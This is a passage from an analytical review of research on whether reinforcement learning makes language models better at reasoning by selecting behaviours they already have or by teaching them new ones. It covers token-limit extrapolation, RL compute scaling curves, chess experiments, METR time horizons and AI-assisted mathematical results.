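Each round only reinforced answers the model already favoured, as a defender of selection can point out, but this does not show that the first model could have added 100-digit numbers. The researchers always took the model's most likely answer and never sampled the first model repeatedly on long sums, so its coverage there is unknown. The method also requires a model that can already solve some slightly longer problems. When Lee and colleagues left the intermediate steps out of multiplication, the model could not do this, and self-training was not feasible.

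### Reasoning past the token limit

In principle, a reasoning model should be able to use more tokens than it had in training, since it can keep trying and checking ideas. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *e3* that most open models did not benefit from the extra tokens. On AIME 2025, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought almost no improvement.

They argue that extra tokens help only if a model can check its work. If it always recognises a right answer, each further guess within a response works like another attempt in pass@k. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on multiplication and on Countdown, a number puzzle whose answers are easy to check. Models trained on Countdown with 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many. On multiplication, which the starting model rarely checked, a sixteenfold increase in tokens added at most 2 points. When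 the model was first fine-tuned on solutions that included checks, reinforcement learning produced a model that benefited from extra tokens.

Setlur and colleagues also ran GRPO without the negative advantages from failed attempts, a control that would have clarified the grammar experiment. Responses stopped getting longer, and the model gained less from extra tokens. Penalising a wrong response also makes the token that ends it less probable, and some of that probability moves to tokens that continue the response, such as "Wait" followed by another check.

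Setlur and colleagues' full method trains first on easy problems with an 8,000-token limit and then on harder ones with a 16,000-token limit. Qwen3-1.7B trained this way kept improving up to 32,000 tokens. They say the training did more than sharpen the starting model, because pass@32 rose as well as pass@1. But the trained model's lead on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points with one attempt to 2.0 with 32, which is close to what sharpening would produce. A 2.0-point lead is less than one problem out of 30.

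Training with a tight limit can have the opposite effect. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens and tested it on AIME problems with different limits:

| Tokens allowed in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
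| After GRPO | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

Training raised the score by 41 points when both models were tested at the training limit, but lowered it by 22 points at 64,000 tokens. The trained model had learned to finish early because responses that ran out of tokens scored zero, even when their reasoning was going well. Supervised fine-tuning on artificially shortened solutions had the same effect, while fine-tuning on naturally short ones did not. The researchers took a version trained at 4,000 tokens, removed the ending of its responses and added "Wait" up to four times, but this did not improve its AIME score at the largest limit.

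The two studies are compatible because Setlur and colleagues chose limits that let the model finish most of its responses, while Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately chose limits that cut most responses off. A higher limit in training can also help in ways that a test on familiar kinds of problems would miss. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that raising the training limit above 256 tokens did not improve pass@10 on problems like those in training, but kept improving it on unfamiliar ones, even when every model had the same limit in the test.

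Another solution is to keep each stretch of reasoning short. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) have a model reason, summarise its progress, discard the reasoning and continue from the summary. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT problems rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. They say that earlier training methods stopped helping at about three to four times the training limit. The untrained model also improved with this procedure, but less, so some of the extrapolation comes from the program that repeats these steps. Each stretch remains about as long as those in training, so the model never handles half a million tokens at once.

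### Length and structure

Longer problems often need differently structured solutions, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has generalised to greater length or to new structures. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separate length from structure using Countdown, representing each solution as a tree. In 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24, the division at the top of the tree has one number on its left and three on its right, so the tree is right-heavy. The tree for (2 × 9 + 6) ÷ 3 = 8 is left-heavy, and the tree for (5 + 3) ÷ (6 − 2) = 2 is balanced.

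Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models by GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts, the models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six. In a separate run, they removed every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these patterns anyway.

Right-heavy solutions remained the least reliable for the smaller models. The table shows how often a four-number solution with division at the top was correct when a model gave it as its final answer:

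| Shape of the solution | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park, Kaur and Arora suggest that right-heavy solutions are hard because the model must write "6 ÷" before it has written the expression that makes the division useful. But the disadvantage is large only in the smallest model, and with subtraction at the top, the 7B model did slightly better on right-heavy solutions than on left-heavy ones.

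The untrained model could already write all the removed patterns, but it very rarely used them on puzzles where they worked, even with 512 times the training budget. A defender of selection could say that training improved the choice of when to use existing patterns, though that choice is most of the difficulty in Countdown, since any program can list the possible expressions. Park, Kaur and Arora do not take a side on whether this is sharpening or discovery.

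### Where extrapolation stops

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model can reason beyond the proof depth it was trained on. Each problem lists facts and rules about invented categories and asks which of four statements follows. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on proofs up to a chosen depth, rewarding only correct answers, and then tested it on deeper ones.

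Training on deeper problems let the model solve deeper ones, but only in proportion to the training depth. The models trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to random guessing at about three times those depths. The number of training steps needed for 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth. With simple if-then rules the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the steps. With the richest logic, which included "and", "or", "not" and "for all", it was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as many. With if-then rules plus only "and", the exponent was 1.33 when the depth was raised gradually during training and 2.36 when the model trained only on the deepest problems.

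This limit bears on the best defence of the selection account, which is that the base model already has a general algorithm and training only makes it reliable. If so, the error rate per step should not depend on the length of the problem. A model that was right 80% of the time at one depth would be right about half the time (0.8³) at three times that depth, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The collapse suggests that the models learned something partly tied to the depths they were trained on. The comparison is rough because these proofs can branch, so tripling the depth may more than triple the number of steps.

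Perfect accuracy on short problems does not show that a model has a general algorithm. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a transformer that reversed 40-symbol strings without error fell to chance by length 50. A different kind of network, designed to learn procedures, mastered a task on inputs of up to 40 symbols in 30 training runs, and 27 of those runs stayed above 96% accuracy at every length up to 500. More training at a fixed length can make extrapolation worse. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) finds that, with standard settings, a transformer's performance on longer texts peaked early in training and then declined.

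The reply is more convincing for large models and simple steps. When Sinha and colleagues corrected all the earlier answers in the running-sum task, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. They could evidently perform the step at any point, and their failures came from their own accumulated mistakes. The other results need the same kind of test, which would also help with the factory programs. For instance, if a starting model already had the procedure and was given the first 60 digits of a correct 100-digit sum, it should get the next digit right about as often as it does near the beginning.

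## Gains that grow with reinforcement-learning compute

If post-training only changes how often a model uses its existing modes, the gains should shrink as training continues and stop once the model uses the best mode for every problem. In the earlier example, where the careful mode solves 80% of problems, accuracy could never pass 80%, no matter how long training ran.

But a flattening curve is weak evidence for this account, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a model can learn only a limited amount from a fixed set of training problems. The factors that determine the final level are more informative, as is whether the range of solvable problems grows along with accuracy.

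### A sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how accuracy grows with training. Most of their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured average accuracy on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

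R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the accuracy the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, about the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 90% of its eventual gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

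Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and accuracy over the next 50,000 closely followed the extrapolation. That run lasted 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as many as the run that produced the long-trained 1.5B models.

A applies to one model, one set of training problems and one training recipe. It is a limit on single-attempt accuracy, so we cannot use it to determine whether the model learned to solve problems it never could before.

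If the selection account is right, the limit should depend mainly on the starting model, because that model supplies the modes. Some of the results fit this. When the researchers undid one component of their final recipe at a time, most versions approached a similar limit and differed mainly in speed. A larger starting model had a much higher limit, and it overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

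Other results fit the selection account less well. In the baseline recipe, computing the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain well above the error margin of about 0.02 suggested by repeated runs of the same recipe. A better loss function, larger batches and a higher limit on response length also raised A. Rounding errors do not change which modes a model has, so 0.52 cannot have been the success rate of its best modes. A defender of the selection account can reply that the weaker recipes never settled on those modes, and that good recipes share a limit. Undoing the precision change in the final recipe made little difference to the 8B model, which supports this reply. But if the reply is right, a fitted limit reflects the recipe as well as the model, and a run that levels off does not show how far selection could have gone.

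### Limits that a short run cannot show

While C is far below C_mid, the gain is roughly (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B, so a high limit with a late midpoint looks almost the same as a low limit with an early one. Suppose two models start at 20% accuracy with B = 1. If one has a limit of 60% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a limit of 100% and a midpoint of 20,000 GPU-hours, their early gains are almost the same.

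| GPU-hours | Accuracy if the limit is 60% | Accuracy if the limit is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 86.7% |

After 2,000 GPU-hours, measurement noise could easily hide the difference of 0.6 points. After 100,000, the difference is 30 points.

With real models, short training runs can leave it unclear whether gains will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted two curves to 200-step runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, a sigmoid, which levels off, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no limit. Over those 200 steps, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs continued to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code bent towards a limit.

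The paper also contains the best argument that steady growth is compatible with the selection account. Its theoretical model has a fixed library of strategies, and at some point in training, the model stops getting better at carrying out each one. After that point, training only moves probability towards strategies that work. Accuracy still closely follows both the sigmoid and the straight line over a limited range of compute, so neither shape is evidence that training has created anything new.

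Selection can also widen coverage at a fixed number of attempts by making a very rare strategy common enough to appear. This may explain the results on the box-moving puzzles. Wu and colleagues had found that a trained model's lead on these puzzles grew with more attempts, and the same happened here after training on mathematics alone. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

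The researchers also looked directly for new strategies. They used a language model to group responses by main idea, taking 16 responses per question from each model. In 12.7% of the trained model's responses, the main idea appeared in none of the base model's responses to that question. On one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. But 16 samples can miss strategies that the base model does use. A strategy it uses 10% of the time has an 18.5% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, so a second batch from the base model would also contain some ideas missing from the first.

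### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

All these studies start from a finished model, so they cannot show how its pretraining affects what reinforcement learning achieves. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages. They used chess because small models can play it reasonably well and a program can check every move. They trained their models in three stages:

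1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, and the whole vocabulary has only 81.
2. In SFT, the models learned to write out several possible continuations from a puzzle position before choosing one. A pretrained model had proposed these continuations, so the "reasoning" consists entirely of chess moves.
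3. In reinforcement learning, the models practised on about 62,000 puzzles with GRPO. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

The main analysis covers 36 runs with different model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and different amounts of pretraining. Few of these runs were long enough to flatten, so Shen and colleagues used a straight line in place of the sigmoid:

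R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20).

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles solved with one attempt, and C is the reinforcement-learning compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the accuracy at 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The second term is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, which depends mainly on T. In the fitted versions, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to that gain.

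Pretraining loss closely predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the two measures ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 points. When they left out every 680M run, the error for those models was nearly 5 points, so predictions for much larger models are uncertain.

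Only the 20M models were trained with reinforcement learning for long enough to show a limit. Ten of them differed only in how much pretraining they had received. Their fitted limits ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with more pretraining generally had higher limits. Finding the limits of the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute per run.

The starting model strongly affects how accurate reinforcement learning can make it. Selection would explain this, since better pretraining supplies better behaviours to select from. But better pretraining may also give the model more useful internal features, which would make it easier to teach something new.

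Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20M model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Their fitted law gives about 20% at the budget where a 50M model first becomes the best choice, and 28% where a 680M model does. These figures are for single-attempt accuracy. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute, because the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly.

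### What happened to individual moves

Shen and colleagues estimated a 50M model's probability of playing each legal move before and during reinforcement learning, averaged over 128 reasoning traces. They first tested whether training had only sharpened the SFT model by raising all its probabilities to the same power, as in power sampling. Sharpening explained 68% of the variation in the trained model's log-probabilities after 50 steps, but only 56% after 750.

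The effect of training depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. Two other changes became more common on hard puzzles. Sometimes a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three, which the researchers call tail discovery. In other cases, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move gained probability. In one hard position, the pretrained model had put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move was the model's first choice, but a different wrong move was also likely. This mixture of changes helps explain why accuracy rose so much more than pass@16.

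None of this counts strongly against selection. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the SFT model could readily produce many of the "discovered" moves. Selection guided by rewards would also make a single power fit poorly. Raising probabilities to a power can only widen existing gaps, whereas the KL-regularised optimum, q · exp(r/β), can raise a rare correct move above a common wrong one. The test rules out blind sharpening, which uses no information about correctness.

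The models considered more alternatives and proposed better moves, but their maximum search depth stayed roughly the same. Deeper search would have been the clearest sign of a new ability.

The link with pretraining may extend beyond chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The later versions again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. The best split of the compute budget probably does not carry over, since chess puzzles have a single correct solution and an exact checker, and no model in the study was larger than about a billion parameters.

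### A trillion-parameter run

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest chess model. During the early part of training, the model's coverage, measured by pass@1024, rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. On that account, both sides of the debate would be partly right.

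The early rise may have ordinary causes, however. The base model tended to give short answers with little reasoning. The reward included a point for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags, and the researchers gradually raised the response limit from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Learning to use the format and write at length could have raised pass@1024 even if the base model could already produce every step of the reasoning. Tang and colleagues themselves say the newly discovered patterns had been "dormant" since pretraining, which is close to what a defender of selection would say.

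Model size made a large difference. After 3,600 steps, the trillion-parameter model scored 89% on AIME 2024, while a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way had reached only 72% after 5,200. The smaller model scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 after reinforcement learning, but 78.0% when the researchers instead fine-tuned its base model on an expert's solutions, apparently from the larger model. Other kinds of post-training can therefore improve a model beyond the level where its reinforcement learning plateaus.

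Tang and colleagues conclude that pretrained knowledge forms "a rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can reach. The plateau they found in pass@1024 does not establish this, because pass@1024 also levels off when a benchmark has few unsolved problems left. A proper test would leave a concept out of the pretraining data and see whether reinforcement learning recovers it. The grammar experiment did this on a tiny scale, and the model learned macros that its pretraining data did not contain.

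Their own model also kept improving after the first round. The researchers fine-tuned the original base model on shortened versions of the trained model's correct solutions, then resumed reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and to 92.5% after the second round. These are single-attempt scores, so they do not show whether coverage began to grow again.

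### More compute than pretraining

Developers now run reinforcement learning on a scale that few of the experiments on coverage come near. Lambert compares the two stages for three models, with some of the figures estimated:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
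| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

Lambert cautions that GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of compute. Much of that time goes to sampling, which uses the hardware less fully, so the share in FLOPs is lower. The trend for whole companies is similar. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

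This spending shows that developers find reinforcement learning worth paying for, but they would do so whether it selected old skills or created new ones. The scale of training also makes the selection account much harder to test, because a fair test has to sample the starting model at least as heavily as the training run did. Beam's developers sampled more than 100 million rollouts. If the starting model used a behaviour once in a million responses, that would be enough to draw it about 100 times. An evaluation with 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems would have only a 3% chance of drawing it at least once.

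### AlphaZero and language

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows that reinforcement learning need not be bounded by its starting policy. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human games. AlphaZero skipped that stage and, as Shen and colleagues note, learned stronger policies from self-play alone. It began with random moves, and nobody could have found master-level chess by sampling random games. Its training counts as selection only in the loose sense that it raised the probability of moves the random policy sometimes made, and no result can contradict a claim of selection in that sense.

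Board games are unusually favourable to this kind of learning. When a player faces a copy of itself, one side can win even if both play badly, so the reward is informative from the start. The opponent improves at the same rate, which keeps the games at a suitable difficulty. AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move and trains its network to imitate the result of the search, so it learns from better moves than the network would have chosen alone.

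Reinforcement learning from scratch is much harder in language than in chess. Shen and colleagues point out that the number of possible actions is enormous and that a randomly initialised model would almost never earn a reward. A typical chess position has a few dozen legal moves, whereas their 1B language model chooses from about 100,000 tokens at every step. Mathematics problems also lack an equally matched opponent, so developers must find problems of the right difficulty. For these reasons, reinforcement learning for language models begins with a pretrained model, and AlphaZero's results do not show how far it can move such a model from its starting point.

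### Time horizons

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. On tasks with checkable answers, it has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

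Progress has sped up as reinforcement learning has taken a larger share of compute. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. The latest figure corresponds to about 110 days.

The pattern of strengths also suggests that reinforcement learning is part of the cause. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Models do worse at tasks that need judgment. METR staff scored evaluations designed by AI and considered none of them useful, and models were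 worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even if reinforcement learning caused most of the growth, the models may only have become more reliable at familiar steps. If errors are independent, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete a 27-hour task about once in 134 million attempts. Its failure in any practical number of samples would therefore not show that later models had gained anything beyond reliability. This calculation is rough because METR added new and harder tasks between the earlier and later measurements.

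### Open mathematical problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open mathematical problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results in 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The models cannot have copied the new proofs from their pretraining data, but a new proof can still come from combining old strategies.

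The search behind such a proof can be enormous. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. If each agent had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding the decisive idea in any given hour, the agents would have had about a 59% chance of finding it. They may have done better than independent sampling would, for example by building on each other's partial results.

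Part of the idea may also have come from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Just knowing which method is promising could greatly shorten a search.

Frontier results like these do not isolate the effect of post-training, because developers changed the base models, the tools and the amount of sampling at the same time. To measure that effect, a lab would have to give an earlier checkpoint of the same model the same tools, instructions and number of agents, after just enough fine-tuning to let it use them. If agents running the earlier checkpoint also found the proof, but more slowly, selection would be a reasonable explanation. If they made no progress even with many times the compute, that would be strong evidence that post-training had added something sampling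 could not supply.
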